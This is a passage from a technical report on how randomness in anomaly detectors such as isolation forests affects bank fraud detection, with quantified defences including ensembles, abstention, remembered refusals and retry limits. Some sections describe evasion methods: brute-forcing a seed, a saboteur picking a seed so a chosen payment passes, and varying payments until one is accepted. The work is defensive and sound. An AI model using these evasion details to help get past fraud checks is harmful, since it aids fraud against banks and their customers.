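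The records are much harder to get than the seed. If the attacker has similar records rather than the same ones, even the correct seed builds different trees, for the same reason that a nightly refit does. The attacker might as well pick any seed and grow 10,000 trees to estimate each payment's long-run score. If the records are similar enough, this estimate differs from the bank's score only by the noise in the bank's own forest, which the safety margin of 0.4 splits described earlier usually covers. An exact copy of the forest would let the attacker aim just past the threshold, so keeping the seed secret only makes this attacker aim about 0.4 splits further.

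An attacker could also find a secret seed by trying every possible value, if the range is small. If the attacker has the exact records, the seed lies between 1 and a billion, and each fit takes a tenth of a second, a thousand processors could try every seed in 28 hours. The attacker would also need the bank's labels for at least 30 payments, since each label can at best halve the number of possible seeds. scikit-learn accepts whole-number seeds up to about 4.3 billion, and searching that full range would take five days.

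### Attacks on the random numbers themselves

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) treats random number generators as a way to attack machine learning systems. It surveys popular software and finds several kinds of weak seed. Keras, a neural network toolkit, uses the text "global_seed" as its default seed. Other programs take the seed from the computer's clock. An attacker who knows such a program's start time to within ten seconds has only about 10 million seeds to try, even if the clock counts microseconds.

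scikit-learn gets its random numbers from NumPy, a library for numerical computing. NumPy's default seeds are hard to guess, but its generators are not cryptographically secure, so someone who sees enough of their output might predict the rest. This matters less for an anomaly detector, because an attacker who sees only labels learns far less than one who sees the random numbers.

Someone who can tamper with the software is a greater threat. Prabhu and colleagues describe attacks on neural networks in which a compromised library manipulates the random numbers to make a model unfair or plant a backdoor. They don't discuss anomaly detectors, but a similar attack on one would be simple. A saboteur could try seeds until one produced a forest that accepts a chosen payment. This takes 15 seeds on average for a payment with a 6.7% chance of acceptance, and about 10,000 seeds, or 17 minutes of fitting,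 for one with a 0.01% chance. The resulting forest would be about as accurate as any other, and nobody could tell from the seed that the saboteur had selected it.

The RNGGuard defence scans a library's code for functions that use random numbers and replaces insecure calls with safer versions when the program runs. A second mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers. In a trial on the neural network toolkit PyTorch, one pass through the training data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 with the replacements and 132 with the tests. The tests would not expose a seed chosen by a saboteur, because the random numbers it produces are statistically normal. The replacements might not help either, since RNGGuard supplies a new generator only where the program has not passed one.

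Prabhu and colleagues say that a seed for security-sensitive uses should be secret, come from a large range and change often. Secrecy and a large range also help against an attacker who tries to copy an anomaly detector, but frequent changes help an attacker who retries, because each new seed gives a refused payment another chance to be accepted.

### Public, secret and changing seeds

The table compares the options for the fraudulent payment with a 6.7% acceptance probability, assuming that the records don't change and the criminal resends the same payment after every new seed.

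| Seed | Chance of acceptance within a year | Attacker who has the training records | How long an acceptance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, never changed | 6.7% | Can copy the detector | All year |
| Secret, never changed | 6.7% | Has to find the seed | All year |
| Secret, changed monthly | 56% | Has to find each new seed | At least until the next month |
| Secret, changed weekly | 97% | Has to find each new seed | At least until the next week |

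In every row, the detector would accept the payment for an average of 24 days a year. Changing the seed raises the risk that the detector accepts the payment at some point from small to large, but shortens each period in which it does. For a bank worried about retries, a secret seed that never changes is the best of the four options.

Changing the seed still makes sense if it leaks or if investigators find a fraud that the detector accepted. After a missed fraud, the operator should check that the new forest flags it. Points that get through tend to have high acceptance probabilities, so a forest built with another seed may accept them too.

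### Detectors without random numbers

A detector with no random step, such as the local outlier factor, has no seed to set. An isolation forest can also run without randomness. The isotree library can choose every split by a fixed rule, and without subsampling, all the trees are then identical. Ahmed and Neamtiu found settings that raised the average agreement between runs of MATLAB's robust covariance from 0.978 to 1.

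The local outlier factor's accuracy depends heavily on the test. Szalai and Horváth report an average AUROC of 0.65 for it on the smaller datasets in the ADBench collection, against 0.76 for the isolation forest. On 20 datasets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), it averages 0.82 and the isolation forest 0.80. On one of these, breastw, its AUROC is 0.96, while Szalai and Horváth measured 0.39. One possible cause is a different number of outliers in the training data, because outliers close together can make each other look normal.

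Attackers can exploit this weakness without any randomness if their refused submissions enter the data. With the usual 20 neighbours, the 21st identical copy has the 20 earlier copies as its nearest neighbours. All 21 points have the same local density, so the local outlier factor is 1 and the detector accepts the point. Twenty-one copies are enough even among a million records, whereas an isolation forest that samples 256 points per tree would rarely include two of them in the same sample.

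ECOD and COPOD also use no random numbers. In outline, ECOD estimates, for each feature, the proportion of points at least as extreme as the one being scored, then adds up the negative logarithms of these proportions. If only 1% of payments are as large as a given payment and 2% come as late at night, its score is $-\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.02$, or about 8.5. COPOD uses a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of the features, but its scores also depend on how extreme each value is.

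Both methods are less accurate than the isolation forest on average:

| Comparison | Isolation forest | COPOD | ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Isolation Forest*, 24 datasets | 0.808 | 0.782 | 0.776 |
| Szalai and Horváth, smaller datasets | 0.756 | 0.732 | 0.721 |
| Szalai and Horváth, all datasets | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.742 |

The isolation forest also beat ECOD on 16 of the 20 datasets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*. These comparisons share many datasets, so they are not independent evidence.

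*Robust Isolation Forest using Soft Sparse Random Projection and Valley Emphasis Method* explains that ECOD and COPOD do badly when normal and anomalous points overlap in most features. On a dataset of spoken vowels, the isolation forest scored 0.76, ECOD 0.59 and COPOD 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A careful fraudster creates this overlap by keeping each transaction's amount, time and place ordinary, so that only the combination is unusual.

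### RIFT

In RIFT, Szalai and Horváth replace the isolation forest's random splits with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points without loops. To score a point $x$, the program follows the tree outwards from $x$ to every other point $k$ and adds up

$$\bar h(x) = \sum_{k \ne x} \frac{d_k}{\ell_k}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the last link on the way to $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the straight-line distance from $x$ to $k$. The ratio measures the link's length relative to that distance. An outlier has one long link nearby and many short ones far away, so its sum is small.

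In an example with four points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 8), the tree links the first point to the second and third, and the third to the fourth. From the point at (6, 8), the long link contributes 1 and the short ones 0.10 and 0.11, for a sum of 1.21. From the point at (0, 0), the short links contribute 1 each and the long one 0.92, for a sum of 2.92. When all the points lie on a line, the sum equals the path length in an isolation forest with infinitely many trees.

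RIFT's best result comes from a randomized version, an ensemble of 100 small spanning trees, each built on a random sample of 256 points. On the full ADBench collection, it tied with the isolation forest, with an average AUROC of 0.7634 compared with 0.7632. The exact version, which has no randomness, scored 0.7526 on the smaller datasets, slightly below the isolation forest's 0.7561. The ensemble's AUROC varied between seeds by about 0.1% of its mean, compared with 2% for the isolation forest, but Szalai and Horváth did not count how many labels flipped.

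The exact version is too slow for large datasets because it considers every pair of points, and 20,000 points make about 200 million pairs. Szalai and Horváth did not run it on anything larger. For bigger datasets they offer a second deterministic version, which considers only links between near neighbours. The table shows how it performed on one card-fraud dataset and three network-attack datasets.

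| Dataset | Isolation forest | RIFT, near neighbours | RIFT, ensemble | ECOD | Time, isolation forest and near-neighbour RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.950 | 1.3 s and 387 s |
| http | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 2.2 s and 49 s |
| smtp | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.5 s and 4.6 s |
| backdoor | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.846 | 0.4 s and 53 s |

On http, the near-neighbour version ranked almost every attack as more normal than almost every legitimate connection. Szalai and Horváth found a milder case on a mammography dataset, where near-identical outliers formed a tight cluster and made one another look normal. The attacks in http may be similar enough to have the same effect. Small random samples break up such clusters, which would explain why the ensemble did well.

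ECOD looks better on these four datasets than in the averages. It matches the isolation forest on card fraud, beats it clearly on backdoor, and is only slightly behind on the other two. A defender who wants a deterministic detector for similar data could reasonably try ECOD first, since it takes at most about two seconds on each dataset.

### Altered retries

A deterministic detector always gives the same payment the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But the attacker can also rely on each label when varying the payment. Suppose the detector accepts a payment of 100 euros and flags one of 5,000 that is otherwise identical. If smaller amounts always look more normal to the detector, the attacker can try the midpoint, see the label and keep halving the gap. Ten attempts locate the largest acceptable amount to within 5 euros. If the detector drew new random numbers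 each time, the attacker would have to repeat attempts near the threshold to get a reliable answer.

A forest with a fixed seed always gives the same payment the same score, but its noise still varies between payments because different payments follow different paths down the trees. A criminal can therefore change details that don't affect the fraud, such as the hour or the shop, until one version happens to get a favourable score. If the noise were independent for each version, trying 20 versions would have the same 75% chance of success as trying 20 new seeds. Similar payments share many of their paths, so the real chance is lower. The local outlier factor, ECOD and the exact version of RIFT have no such noise to exploit.

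These detectors also have no secret parts except their data and settings. Anyone who obtains both has an exact copy of the detector, as with a public seed, and can search for an acceptable version of the payment without sending the bank anything.

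## What larger ensembles, repeated scoring and retry limits achieve

A fixed seed freezes the sampling noise in a forest, whereas adding trees reduces it. Ahmed and Neamtiu measured the reduction on spambase, the collection of emails that Yang and Chen also used, with ten forest sizes from 50 to 500 trees. Average flips fell from 11.3 to 2.8. The running time grew in proportion to the number of trees, so the largest forest took ten times as long as the smallest. (The paper describes the flips as percentages in one sentence and as numbers of points in another, but the ratio is the same either way.)

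Sampling theory predicts almost as large a fall. The noise in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees. If scores lie evenly around the threshold, so is the number of points that the noise can push across it. Ten times as many trees should therefore divide the flips by about 3.2, from 11.3 to 3.6, while the measured fall was fourfold. The difference may be chance, since this is one dataset, or it may be real, because flips become rare very quickly once the noise is smaller than the distance from the threshold to the nearest points.

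The total risk falls slowly as the ensemble grows because some points always lie close to the threshold. The risk from any other point falls much faster. An attacker with 50 tries has an even chance of overcoming a margin of 0.44 splits against 100 trees, but a margin of only 0.20 splits against 500. Halving that margin again, to 0.10 splits, would take 2,000 trees.

Those figures assume that path lengths vary by about two splits from tree to tree, which is close to a measurement on real data. On a dataset of handwritten digits, *Isolation forests* reports an average standard error of about 1.5% of a point's expected depth with 100 trees. At a depth of ten splits, that is 0.15 splits, compared with 0.2 in the bank example. The paper also tests scores based on density instead of depth. The steadiest had a standard error of 2.6% even with 500 trees, so it would need about 1,500 trees to reach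 1.5%.

Giving each tree more data also reduces the variation, but it can lower accuracy. Szalai and Horváth ran their ensemble of small spanning trees with 100 seeds at each of several sample sizes. On a mammography dataset, raising the sample from 4 points per tree to 256 cut the standard deviation of AUROC from 0.003 to 0.001, but AUROC itself fell from 0.914 to 0.859. It fell because larger samples leave the clusters of outliers intact. On the other four datasets, larger samples reduced the standard deviation and raised AUROC.

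### Settings tuned for agreement

In their 2024 study, Ahmed and Neamtiu looked for the settings that produced the fewest flips on each dataset. On the climate simulations, they used 500 trees and gave each tree half of the data. With these settings, a restart let through 1.7% of the true outliers instead of 11.7%. The table gives the averages over all 55 datasets.

| Detector and toolkit | True outliers newly accepted per restart, default and tuned | True inliers newly flagged per restart, default and tuned |
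|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM, MATLAB | 17% and 3.7% | 13.8% and 2.8% |
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 4.4% and 1.4% | 2.9% and 1.2% |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 3.9% and 1.4% | 1.8% and 0.8% |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 2% and 1.2% | 1.1% and 0.9% |
| Robust covariance, MATLAB | 0.1% and 0% | 0.2% and 0% |

These reductions are large but probably somewhat overstated, because choosing the settings with the fewest flips favours lucky ones unless new runs confirm the result. The study also doesn't report how many outliers the tuned detectors catch. For scikit-learn's robust covariance, the improvement came mainly from changing the assumed share of outliers, which moves the threshold. A detector that flags fewer points has fewer that can flip to accepted, but it may let more attacks through on the first try.

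The same trade-off runs through DeAnomalyzer, the tool from their 2023 study. It needs no access to a toolkit's source code, because it only changes settings and compares outputs. In its simpler mode, it works as follows:

1. Fit the detector ten times with the default settings and average the adjusted Rand index over the pairs of runs.
2. Move one setting to the next value on a list, fit ten more times, and compare the averages.
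3. Continue in that direction for as long as agreement rises. If the first step lowers it, go the other way.
4. Keep the best value and move on to the next setting.

With six settings of ten values each, this requires testing at most 60 combinations, compared with a million for an exhaustive search. However, the tool can stop at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

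This mode looks only at agreement. A second mode also uses known outliers and rejects any change that lowers the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of outliers that the detector flags, and the share of flagged points that are outliers. Ahmed and Neamtiu report these averages over 54 datasets:

| Detector and toolkit | Agreement: default, simple mode, F1 mode | F1: default, simple mode, F1 mode |
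|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 0.78, 0.94, 0.84 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.31 |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 0.84, 0.94, 0.88 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.30 |
| Isolation forest, R | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.29 |
| One-class SVM, MATLAB | 0.11, 0.90, 0.78 | 0.13, 0.26, 0.29 |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 0.87, 0.93, 0.91 | 0.25, 0.26, 0.28 |

MATLAB's one-class SVM gained the most, and its F1 doubled. On one dataset, where the ten runs had agreed no more than expected by chance, letting the program choose the kernel scale raised the index by almost 0.5. For MATLAB's isolation forest, the simple mode lowered F1 by 5.8%. For scikit-learn's forest, average F1 stayed the same, though F1 fell on 23 datasets and rose on 30.

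A search that considers only agreement between runs can select a detector that flags nothing, because such a detector gives the same result every time. MATLAB's isolation forest flags nothing at its default setting, so Ahmed and Neamtiu set its assumed share of outliers to 10% before starting the search. A bank that uses the simple mode should compare the number of payments flagged before and after the search.

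On the orthopaedic dataset, forests of 512 trees agreed perfectly over ten runs. Ten runs are too few to support the paper's description of the variation as eliminated, because a point that 6.7% of forests accept still has a 50% chance of being flagged in all ten.

Even the tuned detectors are weak on these datasets. A detector has an F1 of 0.3 if it catches 30% of the outliers and 30% of its flags are correct. An attacker will usually get past such a detector on the first try.

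### Several forests for each payment

A bank can fit several forests for each payment and combine their results. The rule for combining them affects how much retrying helps an attacker only if the forests are new each time, since stored forests would give the same payment the same result.

Averaging the path lengths from five forests of 100 trees is the same as growing one forest of 500. A single 100-tree forest accepts the fraudulent payment 6.7% of the time, so the payment has a 75% chance of getting through within 20 tries. Averaging five forests reduces that chance to 0.8%.

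A majority vote is less effective for the same amount of computing. The bank accepts the payment if at least three of the five forests do, which has the probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

For the payment with $p$ = 6.7%, the vote accepts 0.27% of the time, and at least one of 20 tries succeeds about 5% of the time. A single forest of about 340 trees would do as well. A vote discards information, because a forest that barely accepts the payment counts as much as one that accepts it easily.

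Voting works well when a few fits go badly wrong. In the earlier robust covariance example, 1% of fits settle on a different core and accept the malicious point. Taking the majority vote of five fits cuts the chance of acceptance to one in 100,000 per try, so an attacker with 1,000 tries has a 1% chance of success instead of near certainty.

Both rules make the result more predictable, even when it is wrong. Suppose another fraudulent payment is accepted by 60% of individual forests. A majority vote of five forests accepts it 68% of the time, and the average of five forests' scores accepts it 71% of the time. The detector's long-run result for this payment is "normal", and a larger ensemble produces that wrong result more reliably.

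A stricter rule accepts a payment only if all five forests do. The University of Cambridge's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* calls the two-test version of this the conjunctive or "AND" rule, and contrasts it with the "OR" rule, under which passing either test is enough. An attacker who keeps retrying is in effect using the OR rule, since only one try has to succeed. The stricter rule makes each try less likely to succeed but doesn't limit the number of tries. For the payment that 60% of forests accept, the chance per try falls to 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, yet the chance of at least one acceptance in 20 tries is still 80%.

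The stricter rule flags more legitimate payments. If 2% of forests flag a legitimate payment, the chance that at least one of five does is 9.6%. The bank's overall false-alarm rate may rise less than that, because some legitimate payments may look so odd that every forest flags them, and scoring them with five forests instead of one adds no false alarms.

A bank that can tolerate more false alarms does better to average the five forests' scores and tighten the threshold than to require all five forests to accept. If legitimate scores are spread evenly around the threshold, tightening it by 0.23 splits adds as many false alarms as the all-must-accept rule. The payment that 60% of forests accept then gets through on 2% of tries, and the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 35%, compared with 80% when all five must accept.

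If several detectors share a threshold, requiring all of them to accept a point is the same as judging it by its highest anomaly score. *DCSO* (2019), a paper on combining detectors, cites earlier work which found that averaging the scores brings a limited improvement, while taking the highest is riskier but can improve detection more.

Requiring more votes to flag an observation makes retry attacks easier, even though it sounds stricter. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes a monitoring system that combines several detection methods and offers two voting rules. One flags an observation if half the methods do, and the other requires 75%. Under the 75% rule, four of five forests would have to flag the fraudulent payment. It would get through 3.9% of the time instead of 0.27%, and at least one of 20 tries would succeed 55% of the time. The system also has an override that raises the alarm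 whenever three or more methods do, regardless of the weighted average of their scores.

### Declining to decide

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, train several neural networks with different seeds and have them vote. If the majority is too small to be statistically significant, the ensemble gives no label. At their 5% significance level, at least nine of ten networks have to agree. Five networks can never reach that level, because even a unanimous vote happens by chance 6.25% of the time.

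The team tested this on seven datasets, mostly from lending and medicine. At least two single networks disagreed about 57% of the test points in a small German credit dataset and 4% to 10% in the others. Ordinary voting reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. When ensembles had ten or more networks and could abstain, no two gave the same point opposite labels. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German credit points and 3% to 6% of the points in the other datasets. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 17% and 1% to 4%, respectively.

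These networks learned from labelled examples, unlike most anomaly detectors, but the voting rule works with any detector. Suppose the bank fits ten forests per payment and sends undecided cases to staff. If most forests would flag a fraud, the chance that at least nine of the ten accept it is at most 1.1% per try and at most 19% over 20 tries. A fraud that 60% of forests accept would pass on 4.6% of tries, and staff would see it about 20 times for each time it got through.

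The bank must not let undecided payments through. If it did, the payment with a 6.7% acceptance probability would pass 14% of the time, about twice as often as with a single forest.

None of these rules removes the variation that comes from new data, because forests fitted on the same night all learn from the same records.

### Remembering a refusal

A defender can also leave the detector as it is and stop the retries. The simplest way is to record every flagged payment and refuse it automatically if it comes back. The program can store just a hash of each payment, a short string computed from the payment's details that is the same for identical payments and almost certainly different for any others. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take up 32 megabytes.

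With this record, an identical payment gets only one real chance, as it does with a fixed seed and unchanged data. The protection lasts only as long as the record, which the bank has to keep outside the server process so that a restart doesn't erase it along with the old forest. If the bank refits nightly and deletes refusals from the record after a month, the criminal gets 12 chances a year, as with a seed that changes monthly.

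The hash should cover the details the detector examines but leave out those that differ every time, such as a transaction number. Otherwise no two payments would match.

Recording a refusal and applying it to later tries also prevents honest customers from retrying successfully. If 2% of forests flag a legitimate payment and each try uses a new forest, only one customer in 2,500 is refused twice. If refusals are recorded, the 2% of customers refused on the first try stay blocked until someone at the bank reviews the payment.

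### Matching near-duplicates

An exact record fails as soon as the criminal changes the amount by a cent, because the hash changes completely while the anomaly score hardly changes. Researchers who protect image classifiers have studied this problem since *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of past queries. The defence is meant to detect an attacker who sends a long series of slightly different images to learn how a classifier behaves. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the defence looks for earlier images with similar numbers. The paper also introduced query blinding, a class of attacks designed to get around such defences.

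*Blacklight* (2020) detects near-duplicate images with hashes instead of a neural network. It coarsely rounds the brightness of every pixel, hashes many short overlapping stretches of the rounded image, and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It treats two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints share many hashes. *Blacklight* criticises the earlier defence for clearing its history after each detection, which leaves it open to a persistent attacker with many accounts. A defence against retries needs a permanent history for the same reason.

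Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that such defences can't avoid a trade-off. In their simplest model, the defence rounds each feature to the nearest whole number and treats a query as a repeat if it rounds to the same values as an earlier one. With one feature, the share of altered copies that it recognises is at most

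$$1 - 2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right)(1-f),$$

where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the attacker's changes and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms, the limit is 95% for a $\beta$ of 0.25, 68% for 0.5 and 38% for 1. To recognise larger changes, the defender has to round more coarsely, and then unrelated queries start to match as well.

More features make the defender's task harder, because a change in any one of them can alter the rounded values. With ten features and a $\beta$ of 0.25, the limit falls from 95% to 63%. (The paper's formula for several features gives a limit of nearly 100% here, because it calculates the chance that every feature crosses a rounding boundary, when one is enough.)

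Hooda and colleagues then tested Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA, on two collections of a million images each. Both defences could catch more altered copies only by raising more false alarms. Later papers describe the same weaknesses. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar, and that adaptive attackers can keep their queries just different enough to avoid a match. It proposes judging a query by its relation to the whole history instead of comparing it with one past query at a time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that look alike.

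Payments have the same problem, since people pay the same rent every month and buy the same coffee every morning. But a bank has fewer comparisons to make than the defender of an image classifier. An attacker can learn about a classifier from accepted queries as well as refused ones, so the defender has to compare each query with all the others. A retry attack always starts from a refusal, so the bank can limit its comparisons to payments it has flagged, perhaps 5% of the total. The monthly rent will never match unless the detector has already flagged it.

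Partial recognition also helps against retries. If the filter recognises 95% of altered copies, only about one in 20 reaches the detector, and the criminal's chance of success over the 20 retries drops from 75% to roughly 6%.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* also describes a defence called boundary detection, which looks for a series of queries near the classifier's decision boundary. This could suit anomaly detectors, because retries work best near the threshold. Several flagged payments from one source with scores just beyond the threshold deserve more attention than the same number with scores far beyond it.

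### Limits on attempts

Login systems have long faced attackers who can try again. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require a system to disable a password or device after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST explains the limit with the example of a six-digit code, which an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing in 100 attempts. A lower limit would force more honest users through account recovery.

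The rules for biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, are a closer match for anomaly detectors. A biometric system compares a score with a threshold, and its sensor's measurements are noisy, so the same finger can pass on one scan and fail on the next. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. It allows five consecutive failures, then requires a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, with at most 50 failures in all. Systems that can detect fakes may allow 10 failures before the delay and 100 in all. After the last failure, the system switches biometrics off and offers another way to log in, if the user has one.

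If an impostor's attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 0.5% of the time. The limit works because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed. The same limits would achieve much less against a forest of 100 trees, where the fraudulent payment would get through within five tries 29% of the time and within 50 tries 97% of the time. With 500 trees, the figures are 0.2% and 2%. A limit on attempts and a larger forest therefore work far better together than either does alone.

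A delay between attempts helps less than a cap on the total number of attempts. With a 30-second delay before each, the 45 attempts after the first five take less than 23 minutes. If the bank refits the forest nightly, the criminal has to wait for the next one anyway, so a delay of seconds makes no difference.

NIST recommends ignoring earlier failed logins once a user logs in successfully, because the login shows who the user is. It would be a mistake for a bank to ignore earlier refusals after accepting a payment, which doesn't show who is paying. A criminal could then clear the record with an ordinary purchase. The bank should count all refusals of similar payments over a long period, even if it accepted some payments in between.

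Retry limits can also hurt customers, since an attacker can lock them out by failing on purpose. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, which reproduces a NIST security control on failed logins, explains that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. But a lockout that expires every morning doesn't stop an attacker who is waiting for the nightly refit anyway. Extra checks, such as a phone call to the customer, are a better response than a temporary or permanent lockout.

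A criminal with many accounts can get around a retry limit on each one, just as a network of hijacked computers gets around a limit on each IP address. The bank can reduce this problem by counting refusals for something harder to replace, such as the account that would receive the money.

### The measures side by side

The table shows how each measure affects a fraud that 6.7% of forests accept, a fraud that 60% accept and an honest payment that 2% flag. Each forest has 100 trees unless the table gives another number. The training data stay the same, and the bank fits new forests for every try except in the row for a fixed seed.

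| Measure | 6.7% fraud, first try | 6.7% fraud, 20 identical tries | 60% fraud, first try | Honest payment flagged | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 75% | 60% | 2% | none |
| 500 trees, or an average of five forests | 0.04% | 0.8% | 71% | almost never | five times the computing |
| Majority of five forests | 0.27% | 5% | 68% | 0.008% | five times the computing |
| All five forests must accept | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 7.8% | 9.6% | five times the computing, more reviews |
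| Settings tuned for agreement | usually lower | usually lower | can rise or fall | can rise or fall | many test fits, and known frauds to check detection |
| Fixed seed | 6.7% | 6.7% | 60% | 2%, on every try | an accepted fraud passes every time |
| Remembered refusals | 6.7% | 6.7% | 60% | 2%, until reviewed | storage and reviews |
| Near-duplicate matching | 6.7% | 6.7% | 60% | 2%, plus payments that resemble a refused one | a search for every payment, more reviews |
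| At most five tries | 6.7% | 29% | 60% | 2%, plus lockouts | extra checks on customers |
| 500 trees and at most five tries | 0.04% | 0.2% | 71% | almost never, plus lockouts | five times the computing, extra checks |
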